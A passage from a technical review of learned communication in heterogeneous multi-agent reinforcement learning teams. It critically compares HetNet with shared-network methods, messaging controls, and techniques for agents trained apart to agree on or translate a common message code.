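The short runs are another weakness. Meneghetti and Bianchi trained some of the methods on 3s5z for 6 million steps, and no agents won a battle until about 3 million, so a run of 1 million steps on this map measures early progress at most. In the longer runs, only the networks with edge-type matrices learned to win. The attention network with VDN won a single battle late in training. The paper puts this win at 530 million steps, which is probably a mistake for the 530th evaluation, at 5.3 million steps.

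On 3s5z, the longer runs therefore support the first claim but not the third. They also fit the second, since the agents with attention won barely more often than those without messages. Attention may also have only slowed learning on 1c3s5z, where Meneghetti and Bianchi did not extend the runs. They note that other researchers got different results on these maps with the same message-free methods, perhaps because those researchers used another version of StarCraft.

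### HetNet against shared networks

In 2022, Seraj and colleagues compared HetNet with four methods whose agents share one network: CommNet; TarMAC; IC3Net, in which agents learn when to communicate; and MAGIC, in which a central scheduler selects which agents communicate and an attention mechanism weights the messages.

The experiments used the games Predator-Prey, Predator-Capture-Prey and FireCommander. Predator-Prey has only scouts, so all its agents are identical. In FireCommander, agents with sensors look for hidden fires, and agents without sensors go to the fires and put them out. The table shows the average number of steps over 50 games, with standard errors.

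| Method | Predator-Prey | Predator-Capture-Prey | FireCommander |
|---|---|---|---|
| HetNet | 8.30 ± 0.25 | 9.98 ± 0.36 | 46.4 ± 2.9 |
| CommNet | 8.97 ± 0.25 | 11.3 ± 0.34 | 292.7 ± 3.1 |
| IC3Net | 9.69 ± 0.26 | 11.5 ± 0.37 | 276.0 ± 5.5 |
| MAGIC | 10.6 ± 0.50 | 10.8 ± 0.45 | 298.1 ± 23.3 |
| TarMAC | 18.4 ± 0.46 | 17.0 ± 0.80 | 248.1 ± 7.0 |

HetNet was fastest in all three games, including the one with identical agents. That game has only one class of agent, so HetNet's agents share a single encoder and decoder too. Its lead there must have another cause, such as its attention layers or the way it learns.

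If class-specific messages were the main reason for HetNet's success, its lead should grow when the team becomes mixed. It grew only over CommNet, which needed 8% more steps than HetNet in Predator-Prey and 13% more in Predator-Capture-Prey, where the team is mixed. The gap shrank from 17% to 15% for IC3Net, from 28% to 8% for MAGIC and from 122% to 70% for TarMAC.

The differences are also small compared with their standard errors. In Predator-Capture-Prey, HetNet beat MAGIC by 0.82 steps, with a standard error of about 0.58. These errors include how much a trained policy's results vary from game to game, but not the variation between training runs, which can be larger.

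Lowe, Foerster and colleagues warned about comparisons of this kind in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). When two methods differ, a higher reward may come from better actions rather than better communication. The missing experiment would run HetNet with one encoder and one decoder shared by both classes of agent, and everything else unchanged.

### Shared messages and silence in the capture game

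Without messages, HetNet takes about 20 steps in Predator-Capture-Prey instead of 10. When Seraj and colleagues limited the range of the messages instead of removing them, the result changed little.

The result without messages counts against the second and third claims for this game, because all four shared methods needed fewer than 20 steps. The comparison is indirect, since the baseline is HetNet without messages rather than, for example, CommNet without messages. But nothing in these results suggests that shared messaging was worse than no messages.

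The average of 20 steps is surprisingly low. A capturer without any information has to try one cell after another, and each new cell takes one step to enter and one to attempt a capture. It can try its kth cell no earlier than step 2k − 1, which averages 25 steps over the 25 cells. An average of 20 therefore suggests that the games stopped at a time limit.

If the limit was 20 steps, the team without messages almost never won. Even a perfect blind search would have averaged at least 16 steps, because each unfinished game would have counted as 20. CommNet, IC3Net and MAGIC did clearly better, averaging 10.8 to 11.5 steps. TarMAC averaged 17.0, so its messages may have been of little use.

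### A time limit in FireCommander

The gap is far larger in FireCommander, where HetNet takes 46 steps and the shared methods take 248 to 298. One reason is that the fire spreads to a new place at each step while the old place keeps burning, so a slow team has more and more fires to find. A modest weakness in communication could therefore turn into complete failure.

A time limit probably affects these numbers as well. The main text of the 2022 paper does not give one, but the scores suggest a limit of about 300 steps. If so, the averages for CommNet and MAGIC mean that these teams hardly ever put out all the fires.

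With 50 games, MAGIC's standard error of 23.3 implies a standard deviation of about 165 steps, which is impossible for an average of 298 if no game lasts longer than 300. Either some games ran much longer than 300 steps or the 23.3 is not a standard error.

The paper's headline figure depends on the step limit. Seraj and colleagues report that HetNet improves on the next-best method by 8.1% to 434.7%. The lower figure comes from the game with identical agents and the upper one from FireCommander, where TarMAC needed 248.1 steps and HetNet needed 46.4. A team that never finishes is scored as having used every step allowed, so a higher limit would have made HetNet's advantage look larger without any change in how well the agents played.

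FireCommander is the best evidence in this study for the first claim, though here too HetNet differs from its rivals in more than its encoders. It cannot settle the other two claims because Seraj and colleagues report no result without messages for this game. Such a baseline might not have helped much, because if a team without messages also reached the limit, we could not tell whether shared messages had no effect or did harm.

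### The 2026 results

The extended version of the study tested all methods on the same 100 starting positions. HetNet again needed the fewest steps in both mixed games, and none of the four shared methods learned to play FireCommander well. The size of HetNet's lead in the small games is less clear, because the abstract gives a range of 5.84% to 707.65% and the results section gives 5.91% to 1,131%.

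This version compared HetNet, with its new map inputs and PPO training, to shared methods that had older training settings. For those methods, Seraj and colleagues used the original authors' code and settings and the usual lists of numbers as inputs, but gave the methods' critics access to the global state.

They also trained HetNet with both the 2022 method and PPO. In the medium-sized games, PPO improved HetNet's performance by 305% to 1,166%. HetNet's lead over the shared methods in the medium and large games ranged from 32.5% to 1,166%, so better training alone can make as much difference as using HetNet instead of a shared method.

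Seraj and colleagues could not fully reproduce their earlier scores for HetNet with the 2022 training method. They say corrections to the games do not explain the discrepancy, and suspect that the cause is details of the code or test conditions that the earlier paper did not specify. They consider the ranking of the methods unchanged. But some methods in the 2022 table are less than one step apart, so a small difference in the set-up could change their order.

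They also ran the small FireCommander game on real robots at the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory. One robot with sensors discovered a fire, and the robot without sensors then drove there and put it out. This shows that robots can carry out the learned plan, but they did not compare it with other methods in this test.

### Noise and bandwidth

HetNet's noise tests offer another way to see what happens when messages carry less information. Seraj and colleagues trained the small Predator-Capture-Prey team with 16-bit messages and flipped each bit with probability

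p = Q(√(2E/N₀))

Here E/N₀ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. At a ratio of 3.24 decibels, which the paper describes as poor, HetNet needed only 4.57% more steps than with a perfect channel. By the formula, 2% of the bits flip at this ratio, so about 72% of the messages arrive without an error. HetNet therefore tolerates occasional errors, but the noise is milder than "poor" suggests.

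With stronger noise, the number of steps levelled off near 20, the same as without communication. The agents had trained with the noise, so they could learn to ignore messages that were mostly random. This suggests that agents do no worse with useless messages than with none, though if 20 steps was also the time limit, no result could have been worse.

Two further tests varied the noise between pairs of agents. In the first, the signal weakened with distance. Performance dropped considerably even at high signal strength, but it stayed better than without communication as long as the signal was stronger than the noise. In the second, the signal was weaker between scouts and capturers than within each class, as may well be true of real mixed teams, but this made only a slight difference to performance.

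HetNet's best-known figure is a 200-fold saving in bandwidth, which comes from comparing its 32-bit messages with the real numbers that the other methods send. Seraj and colleagues counted each single-precision number as 64 bits, but it has 32. The correct saving is about 100-fold for 32-bit messages and 50-fold for 64-bit ones.

If the sender also has to transmit 128 bits of attention scores, a 32-bit message grows to 160 bits and the saving shrinks to about 20-fold, which is still considerable. With 64-bit messages, HetNet needed 9.90 steps in the capture game, about the same as with real-valued messages.

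### Random messages

An agent can in principle learn to ignore messages that don't help it. In *HAMMER*, Gupta, Srinivasaraghavan and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works. In their system, a central agent receives the observations of all the other agents and sends each of them a single number as a message. The other agents share one policy and cannot send messages.

In the main task, three agents have 25 steps to cover three landmarks without colliding. Gupta and colleagues trained each version five times for 500,000 games. Agents with learned messages did better than agents without messages. The gain was small when the central agent learned only from rewards, as in RIAL, and much larger when gradients flowed back from the receivers, as in DIAL.

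When they replaced the messages with random numbers as a control, the agents did only slightly worse than agents without messages. One meaningless number alongside 18 useful ones is evidently easy to ignore. Longer messages from many senders might be harder to ignore, and some networks also make ignoring messages harder. In CommNet, for instance, an agent broadcasts the same vector it uses to choose its own action, so conflicts over what to send can also affect how it acts.

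Performance fell drastically when each agent received all 54 numbers observed by the team. Gupta and colleagues think the agents had too much information to process. There may be a simpler reason. If all three agents received the same numbers in the same order, their shared policy could not distinguish between them.

They also tested a mixed team in which one agent could not see the other two. Messages helped this team with every training method, even though all three receivers used the same weights to read them. This contradicts the second and third claims for shared decoders. The experiment doesn't test shared encoders, because the only sender was the central agent, which saw everything and wrote a separate message for each receiver.

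### A recent comparison with silent teams

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) tested this more directly in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*. Their method, MARC, combines messages by attention and trains them to help predict what the agents will observe next. All agents share one network with an agent indicator. They compared MARC with CommNet, TarMAC and MASIA, another method with shared messages, and with two no-communication baselines, VDN and QMIX. Like VDN, QMIX combines the agents' estimated returns into a team estimate, but it is not restricted to adding them.

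Two of the StarCraft maps used to test MARC have mixed teams. On one, an overseer and two roaches fight four reapers, and only the overseer knows where the enemy is. As in Predator-Capture-Prey, some agents depend on another's information. QMIX with MARC won more often on this map than any other method. On MMM2, which has three types of unit, adding MARC's messages improved QMIX strongly and VDN somewhat.

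A shared network with an agent indicator can therefore learn messages that help a mixed team. This is good evidence against the second and third claims as general rules. The result doesn't affect the first claim, because Pina and colleagues did not test a method with class-specific messages.

The older methods were less reliable. CommNet did reasonably well on some maps but failed on MMM2, and TarMAC and MASIA also did poorly in several tasks. Some of these failures occurred with identical agents, so differences between agents are not the obvious explanation. In one game, four identical predators had to catch two moving prey, and the team lost points whenever an agent attempted a capture alone. Agents could manage without messages when the penalty was moderate, but not when it was higher. At the higher penalties, TarMAC and MASIA also failed, while CommNet and MARC succeeded.

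A shared method that fails in a mixed team may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the mix. To show that the mix is the cause, an experiment has to test the same method on a comparable team of identical agents, as the 2022 HetNet study did with Predator-Prey.

### Simple methods in mixed teams

Some mixed teams also do well without learned messages. Dansereau, Lopez Yepez and colleagues (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge*, introduced a set of test games called HeMAC because most existing games had either simple tasks or only slightly different agents. HeMAC has up to three types of agent:

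- Quadcopters can reach targets but see only a short distance.
- Observers fly fast and see further through a forward-facing camera, but cannot reach the targets.
- Provisioners are ground vehicles that drive on roads, recharge quadcopters and collect targets.

Observers can pass target positions to quadcopters in a fixed format, so the agents do not have to invent a code. In the harder games, quadcopters also have limited batteries, and observers can transmit only when near a building.

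Dansereau and colleagues trained three standard methods, IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX, ten times each for 1 million steps. In IPPO, each agent learns with PPO from its own experience. MAPPO adds a critic that sees the global state during training. They used QMIX with padding. They also wrote simple rules by hand, such as having quadcopters fly towards any reported target.

IPPO and MAPPO clearly beat the hand-written rules in the simplest game but not in the harder ones. In the game with all three types of agent, MAPPO did worse than both IPPO and the rules. QMIX did worst overall, possibly because it assumes similar agents. IPPO, the simplest of the learning methods, did best of them with the most varied team, although the others may have needed more than 1 million training steps. The agents also had no memory, which is a handicap in such games.

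Sharing weights within each type did not improve IPPO's results. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* reports a much bigger difference in a HeMAC game with two drones and two observers. After 3 million steps, agents with separate networks averaged 125, while agents that shared a network within their type averaged −4. This seems to contradict the finding of Christianos and colleagues, whose warehouse robots did best when each group had its own shared network.

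Small team size may explain part of this. With only two agents of each type, sharing only doubles the experience each network gets. But two drones with the same sensors and actions should not interfere with each other so badly that they learn nothing, so the poor score may also reflect a problem with that particular set-up. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 142 for the separate networks.

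The same study tested whether rotating teammates during training made agents more adaptable. The average score with unfamiliar teammates rose from 129 to 175, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither HeMAC study tested learned messages, so neither provides direct evidence on the three claims. Given their results, though, a new communication method for mixed teams should have to beat IPPO as well as older communication methods.

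### Checking whether agents use their messages

When a team with messages does well, the messages may not be the reason. Lowe and colleagues say that communication requires both positive signalling, which means that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, and positive listening, which means that messages change what the receiver does. They found that most measures in use at the time covered only signalling.

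One such measure, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Suppose a scout moves right half the time and left half the time, and always sends 1 before moving right and 0 before moving left. Its speaker consistency is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two equally likely actions. But the measure does not involve the capturer, so it would still be 1 bit if the capturer ignored every message.

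Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple games in which two players can send messages before choosing actions, and a table sets the rewards for each combination of actions. In one case, the messages revealed what the sender was about to do but had no effect on the other agent. They explain this as a by-product of the task and the network's structure. For example, if the same layers produce both the message and the action, the two can be related even when neither agent benefits.

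They proposed a measure of listening called the causal influence of communication, which tests how a receiver's action probabilities change when only its incoming message changes. Suppose the two messages are equally common, and the capturer moves right with probability 0.9 after receiving 1 and 0.1 after receiving 0, and otherwise moves left. Its action then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the message. It would carry none if both probabilities were 0.5.

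Researchers can also interfere with the messages of a trained team and see how its performance changes:

| Check | What a drop in performance indicates |
|---|---|
| Replace messages with zeros | The agents rely on the channel, or zeros are an unfamiliar input |
| Replace messages with random values | The agents rely on the channel, or the values are unlike real messages |
| Shuffle messages between different moments or games | The agents rely on what the messages say about the current situation |

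Shuffling is the most informative of the three because the receiver still gets realistic messages. Only their connection to the current situation is lost.

None of these checks can replace training a team without messages. Suppose a team finishes in 12 steps with its normal messages and in 25 with shuffled ones, while an identical team trained without messages finishes in 10. The first team depends on its messages, but it would have done better if trained without them. Messages may also slow a team's learning even if the team ignores them after training, which these checks would miss.

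For mixed teams, it would make sense to run the checks separately for each edge type, because an average over all messages can hide a failure between two classes. In Predator-Capture-Prey, shuffling the messages from scouts to capturers should make the team much slower, but shuffling those from capturers to scouts should make little difference, because a capturer has only its own position to report.

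## Agreeing on a message space without a shared network

Two robots from different manufacturers may have to work as a team even if neither company gives the other access to its network. HetNet's bits do not solve this problem, because its encoders and decoders learn their common format together, with gradients passing from receivers back to senders. Robots from separate companies may share only the messages they exchange, the situations they encounter together and perhaps a reward. They need another way to agree on a shared message space, a format in which a message means the same thing whoever sends it. At the very least, each robot must learn to interpret the other's messages.

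### Why reward alone is a weak teacher

Without gradients between agents, an encoder may not learn at all. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina, Artaud and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that use one network to act and another to write messages. An agent's error depends on its own policy and on the messages it receives, so if the whole team shares one message network, the error reaches that network through those messages. But when each agent has its own message network, its error depends on its teammates' message networks, which it cannot change, and not on its own. Its message network therefore keeps its random starting weights.

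Pina and colleagues also feed each agent's message into its own policy, so that the agent's error depends on what it writes. They report that independent agents can learn to communicate this way. However, training then favours messages that are useful to the sender. This may be enough in Predator-Capture-Prey, where scouts and capturers both need the target's position, but it would not be for a speaker that cannot move, since its message cannot improve any decision it makes.

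RIAL, the method in which Foerster and colleagues treat messages as actions, avoids this problem because the sender learns from the team's reward. But a useful message increases that reward only if the listener acts on it, and the listener has no reason to use messages until they carry useful information. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting equilibrium, in which the speaker sends random symbols, the listener ignores them, and neither gains by changing alone.

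One might expect a slight improvement by either agent to break this deadlock, but often it does not. Suppose the target is on the left 60% of the time, and a scout reports the correct side with probability q. When the scout reports "right", the target is still more likely to be on the left as long as

0.6 × (1 − q) > 0.4 × q, or q < 0.6

Until q reaches 0.6, the capturer does best to go left whatever the message, so the scout gets no extra reward for raising q from 0.50 to 0.55. Many training methods also add a bonus for random choices to encourage exploration, which pulls q back towards 0.5.

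Eccles and colleagues tested this with a simple game. The speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees another digit and must name the sum. When trained by reward alone, the agents did not use the channel in any of the 50 runs, and their final reward was 0.1, the same as they could have earned without it.

Two additional training objectives helped, one for positive signalling and one for positive listening. The signalling objective builds on the mutual information between the speaker's message m and its situation x,

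I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

where the entropy H measures how unpredictable the message is. Maximising this quantity directly led to poor solutions, so the objective makes messages varied overall and keeps H(m | x) near a target, typically half of its maximum. The listening objective rewards the listener for having different action probabilities with the message than without it.

Eccles and colleagues also built Treasure Hunt, a game that resembles Predator-Capture-Prey. One agent can find the treasure easily but never reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search several tunnels. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the agents clearly benefited from the channel.

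| Additional objective | Digit sum | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit game, each objective first increased what the other agent could gain from the channel, as expected if the objective breaks the deadlock from one side. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener did not help. A speaker can influence a listener with messages that are unrelated to what the speaker sees.

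These objectives get agents to use the channel but do not determine what they should say. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the agent that could see the treasure reported on only one of the four tunnels and left its partner to search the others.

### Grounding messages by reconstruction

A sender can learn informative messages before anyone listens if it has a reason to describe what it sees. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, train each agent to write messages from which it could rebuild its own observation. An image network first reduces the observation o to 128 numbers, φ(o). An encoder E turns these into a message of ten bits, and a decoder D tries to recover the 128 numbers. Training reduces the loss

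L = ‖φ(o) − D(m)‖², where m = E(φ(o))

Both E and D belong to the sender, so this step needs nothing from the sender's teammates. The listening part of each agent still learns from reward, but it no longer depends on a useful code appearing by chance, because the messages soon start to vary reliably with what the sender sees.

Reconstruction makes messages informative but does not make two agents use the same code. In the example with two opposite sensors, A and B could each send x or −x, because each agent's decoder can learn to undo its own encoder. A receiver that averaged the messages might still get zero. The agents in this study instead concatenate incoming messages, so each can learn to interpret each teammate's messages separately.

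Lin and colleagues tested the method in three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photograph and must name which of ten categories the other's photograph belongs to. In the second, two agents must open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue one first ends the game without a reward. In the third, three agents search for a goal on a 15×15 grid, and each sees a 7×7 patch of it. The table shows averages over ten training runs. The first two columns give rewards, with a maximum of 1, and the third gives the number of steps.

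| Messages | Photographs | Doors | Finding the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Learned from reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Learned from reward, with signalling and listening objectives | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Learned by reconstruction | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

Reconstruction worked best in every task, although the agents still misnamed many photographs. For comparison, Lin and colleagues let agents send their policy's entire hidden vector, which scored 0.35, 0.91 and 111 steps, so ten bits were enough for these tasks.

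Training the messages further with reward made the results worse in the first two tasks and no better in the third. Longer training did not help, nor did alternating between reconstruction and reward. Lin and colleagues suspect that training with reward brings back the problem of finding a matching speaker and listener at the same time.

A sender trained only to reconstruct its observation ignores what the other agents need. Suppose an observation has two unrelated entries, a with variance 9 and b with variance 1, and the message has room for one number. Sending a leaves a reconstruction error of 1 and sending b leaves an error of 9, so the encoder will send a even if the team's reward depends only on b.

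The second limitation, which matters more for mixed teams, is that all agents in the study had the same architecture and reconstruction loss. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. The agents also had the same kind of view, so a receiver had often seen the sort of thing a message described.

### A receiver with a different sensor

A receiver can learn to understand messages based on a sense it lacks if that sense and its own reveal a common cause. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026), the sender hears a sound, such as a dog barking, and the receiver must pick the matching picture from several candidates. The two exchange messages with a fixed number of bits until the receiver decides. Pitzer and Mihai trained each pair together and compared these pairs with pairs in which both agents hear sounds.

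With 50 bits per message, the mixed pair reached 85% accuracy and the matched pair 87%. With five bits, the mixed pair fell to 70% while the matched pair stayed at 87%. The matched pair reached only 82% with ten bits, so differences of a few points mean little. The receiver's uncertainty is a more consistent sign of the mismatch, since it was higher in the mixed pair at every message length. The agents could still communicate when the receiver had a different sensor, but short messages were less reliable.

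The sender's messages still reflected the kind of input it received. In tests with artificial sounds, low-pitched sounds produced similar messages even when the receiver could only see pictures. Some bits varied between examples of the same category, and flipping them affected a receiver that saw pictures less than one that heard sounds. The sender probably used part of the message for acoustic details that didn't help the receiver that saw pictures.

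Agents with the same sensor don't necessarily understand each other either. Pitzer and Mihai paired a sender that had learned to communicate with a picture receiver with a sound receiver from another team. Accuracy was 9.2%, no better than chance. It rose to 53% after two rounds of further training and 84% after 100, but the sender's accuracy with its original partner fell from 82.5% to 71%. The sender's code was specific to the partner it had trained with, and learning a new code partly overwrote it.

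### Messages as a joint guess about the world

Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend reconstruction from one agent to the group. Their method, MARL-CPC, builds on collective predictive coding, a theory in which a group's messages are a joint guess about a hidden state of the world that explains what all its members observe. For two agents with observations x₁ and x₂ and messages m = (m₁, m₂), the model is

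P(x₁, x₂, m) = P(m) P(x₁ | m) P(x₂ | m)

Each agent i has an encoder Qᵢ that chooses its message from its own observation, and a decoder that predicts its own observation from everyone's messages. It maximises

Jᵢ = E[log P(xᵢ | m)] − KL(Qᵢ(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ))

The first term rewards good predictions. The second penalises the encoder for departing from a default distribution over messages, which was uniform in these experiments. The sum of J₁ and J₂ is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to everything the group observes. If the second term is removed and the decoder uses only the agent's own message, the method becomes that of Lin and colleagues.

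The agents do not fully optimise this joint objective. Agent 1's message also affects J₂, because agent 2's decoder uses it, but each agent follows only the gradient of its own J. Training therefore does not teach agent 1 to help agent 2 predict what agent 2 sees. The joint decoder can still affect what agents say, because an agent gains little by describing what it sees if a teammate's message already reveals it.

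The policy receives all the messages and learns from reward, but its gradient does not reach the encoder. Agents can therefore learn to send useful messages even when they gain nothing by sending them. Yoshida and Taniguchi tested this in games where each agent has its own reward, whereas most work in this field uses cooperative teams.

In the first game, a hidden state is either left or right, and only one of the two agents sees it. Each agent chooses a side and earns 1 if it is correct and −0.1 if not. The informed agent can earn its full reward without helping the other. If the other guesses, the two earn an average total of 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, out of a maximum of 2. Agents with MARL-CPC came close to 2, while agents that treated messages as actions did no better than silent ones.

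In the second game, agent A sees where a reward is buried on a 4×4 grid but cannot move and never receives any reward itself. Agent B knows only its own position and must dig in the right cell. MARL-CPC again did significantly better than both a baseline without communication and one that treats messages as actions.

To check whether the agents relied on the messages, Yoshida and Taniguchi replaced them with random values or zeros in 100 trials of each game. Performance dropped significantly both times. Together with the comparison against silent agents, this is good evidence that the messages were useful and that the agents hadn't merely come to depend on them.

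It is less clear that joint inference was the reason. At the start of the second game, the reward's location gives no information about B's position, so A's message can hardly help predict what B will observe. A's encoder learns to describe the location because A has to reconstruct it, and B learns what the description means by digging. Separate autoencoders might have done as well, but Yoshida and Taniguchi did not include them in the comparison.

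They also changed the first game so that both agents earn a reward of 1 only if both are correct. Treating messages as actions then worked too, although the agents learned more slowly and finished with lower rewards. Agents can therefore learn a code from reward when the game is small enough and the sender benefits from being understood.

### Proposing and accepting a description

Agents can also settle on a common code without any task or reward. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, two agents look at slightly different versions of the same photograph and agree on a caption. A caption is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the tokens mean nothing at first. Each agent has a pretrained image encoder, which stays fixed, and an untrained language network. One round works as follows:

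1. The speaker generates a caption c* for the photograph.
2. The listener generates its own caption c for its version of the photograph.
3. The listener calculates how well each caption predicts its own visual features v, and accepts the speaker's caption with probability r = min(1, p(v | c*) / p(v | c)).
4. The listener trains its language network on the accepted caption, or on its own if it rejected the proposal.

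If the speaker's caption predicts the listener's features better than the listener's own caption does, the listener always accepts it. If it predicts them half as well, the listener accepts it half the time. The agents go through all of the roughly 118,000 photographs this way and then swap roles. They exchange no gradients or rewards.

The rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated probability distribution. The goal is to sample captions that fit both agents' views, with probability proportional to p(v | c) · p(c | speaker's view). The speaker already proposes captions roughly in proportion to the second factor, so that factor cancels and the listener only has to check the first. The match is only approximate because the speaker's two ways of scoring captions, by generating them and by comparing them with an image, start out unrelated.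 Their correlation rose from −0.03 to about 0.77 over 40 rounds of training.

The study compared three pairs of image encoders. Agent A always used the larger version of DINOv2. Agent B used the same encoder, a smaller version of it, or MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. To measure how similarly two encoders represent images, the researchers calculated the distance between every pair of images in each encoder's output and correlated the two sets of distances.

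The table shows averages over three training runs, with the scores of silent agents in brackets. Caption agreement is the correlation between distances among A's captions and distances among B's. Visual information is the share of variation in one agent's visual features that the other's captions can predict, beyond what shuffled captions can. In the retrieval test, an agent picks its partner's caption for a picture from ten candidates.

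| | Same encoder | Moderate mismatch | Strong mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the encoders | 1.000 | 0.417 | 0.074 |
| Caption agreement | 0.94 (0.04) | 0.87 (0.04) | 0.67 (0.02) |
| Visual information | 0.31 (0.05) | 0.29 (0.04) | 0.12 (0.03) |
| Correct caption retrieved | 92% | 88% | 59% |
| Captions in common use | 78 | 47 | 11 |

Agents with very different encoders could still communicate to some extent, but their code became coarse. A typical shared caption covered 33 test images when the agents had the same encoder and about 550 when their encoders were strongly mismatched, although the second figure varied enormously between runs.

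The acceptance rule was essential. In the pair with a moderate mismatch, agents that accepted every proposal ended up with only three or four different captions, compared with about 90 under the normal rule. Their captions still agreed well, with a correlation of 0.77, so agreement alone does not show that a code carries information. Agents using the normal rule found the right picture for a caption 62% of the time. Agents that accepted proposals at random, but equally often, did so 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

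The common code also reflected agent A's view more than agent B's, most clearly when the mismatch was strong. A could match B's captions to pictures 70% of the time, but B could match A's only 48% of the time. B's captions even followed A's visual distances more closely than B's own. B's captions predicted 13% of the variation in B's visual features, compared with 34% when B had never communicated. Both figures varied widely across the three runs, so learning a common language may have made B worse at describing its own view, but how much worse is uncertain.

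DINOv2's visual features may be easier to describe in short captions. Training order is another possible cause, because A spoke first in every round and so B was the first to learn from its partner's captions. Swapping the encoders between the two roles would distinguish these explanations.

### One code for seven vision networks

Differences in vision matter much less when gradients can pass between agents. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) used seven pretrained vision networks with different architectures and training methods. The sender sees a picture and sends 16 or 64 real numbers, and the receiver must find the same picture among 64. The vision networks stay fixed, and training changes only the small layers that write and read messages.

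With messages of 16 numbers, pairs with the same vision network reached 99.3% accuracy and pairs with different networks reached 95.3%. With 64 numbers, both kinds of pair reached about 99%. Mahaut and colleagues found no significant link between how similarly two networks represent images and how well they communicate, whereas every score in the captioning game fell as the mismatch grew. Several differences between the games could explain this. In Mahaut and colleagues' game, the receiver's errors trained the sender, messages could carry much more information, and five of the seven networks had been trained to classify the same collection of photographs. Scores near 100% also make any link harder to detect.

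Mahaut and colleagues' experiments with symbols instead of real numbers support the first two explanations. Pairs with different networks reached 71% accuracy when they chose from 256 symbols and were trained with an approximate gradient. Training by reward alone again worked poorly, even though communication was the only thing to learn. A community of all seven networks trained this way reached at most 5.6% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

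Training all seven networks together produced something close to a shared message space. Different senders used similar messages for the same picture, whereas when pairs were trained separately, their senders' messages for the same picture differed as much as messages for unrelated pictures. Mahaut and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise objects from one sender's messages, and it worked about as well on the other senders' messages without further training.

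A new agent could learn the existing code quickly while the other agents stayed fixed. With 64-number messages, every newcomer reached at least 90% accuracy in less time than retraining the whole community. A manufacturer could therefore publish a code and let others fit their robots to it, though each newcomer would still need gradients from agents that already use it.

The mismatch became visible when the pictures were unlike those in training. The table shows accuracy with 64-number messages.

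| Test pictures | Same vision network | Different networks | Community of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| New categories | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| Scenes | 100% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Faces | 98.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| Low-resolution photographs | 80.5% | 25.8% | 27.8% |

Two copies of the same network can communicate using any detail they both compute, including those that distinguish faces. Different networks probably share fewer such details, and training on ordinary photographs did nothing to align the ones that matter for faces. A team may therefore communicate almost perfectly in training but fail in a new place, even though its sensors and code have not changed.

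### What two agents can agree on

All these methods depend on evidence that both agents can connect to the same state of the world. Suppose agent A can sense an object's colour and shape, and agent B its shape and weight. In the captioning game, A proposes "red and round". B can check "round" against its own sensors, but if colour is unrelated to weight, it has no evidence for preferring "red and round" to "green and round", because both predict its observations equally well. B may copy A's word for red, but it cannot tell when to use the word.

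The capturer in Predator-Capture-Prey is an extreme case, because at the start of a game every caption for the target's location predicts the capturer's own position equally well. The ratio r is then always 1, so the capturer would accept every proposal. The two visual agents ended up with only a few captions when they followed that rule.

Actions and rewards can supply the missing evidence. If the capturer goes to column 4 after a certain message and the capture succeeds, it learns something about the message that it could not have learned from its sensors. This is how agent B learned to read messages about buried rewards. But B can learn only distinctions that affect what it experiences. If red and green objects have the same weight, require the same actions and bring the same reward, B cannot learn which word means which colour, though this does not hurt the team's performance.

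Agents therefore need shared experience as well as a suitable training method to develop a common code. The visual agents had photographs of the same scene, the sound and picture agents had matching examples, and the digging agent had rewards that depended on what its partner saw. Two robots that have never worked in the same place have no such experience, and fitting a map between their networks after training would still require it.

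## Translating between agents trained apart

Agents trained apart can communicate without retraining if a translator converts the messages between them. Suppose two companies have each trained scouts and capturers as a team, and a scout from the first company now has to work with a capturer from the second. The capturer can read only the code its former scouts used, so the translator has to turn the new scout's vector for a scene into the vector a former scout would have sent. Engineers fit the translator after the agents have been trained, keeping all the agents' networks frozen.

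### Why the codes differ

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained the same small autoencoder several times on the same handwritten digits. Its encoder reduces each image to two numbers, which give a point on a plane. The distances between the points were nearly the same each time, but their coordinates differed, as if the plane had been rotated or reflected. They attribute these differences to random factors in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images.

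Agents trained apart can learn different codes that work equally well. Suppose a decoder starts by multiplying the message m by a matrix D. If the encoder sends Rm instead, where R is a rotation, and the decoder uses DR⁻¹ in place of D, the result is still DR⁻¹Rm = Dm. The agents act as before and earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not determine which code they learn.

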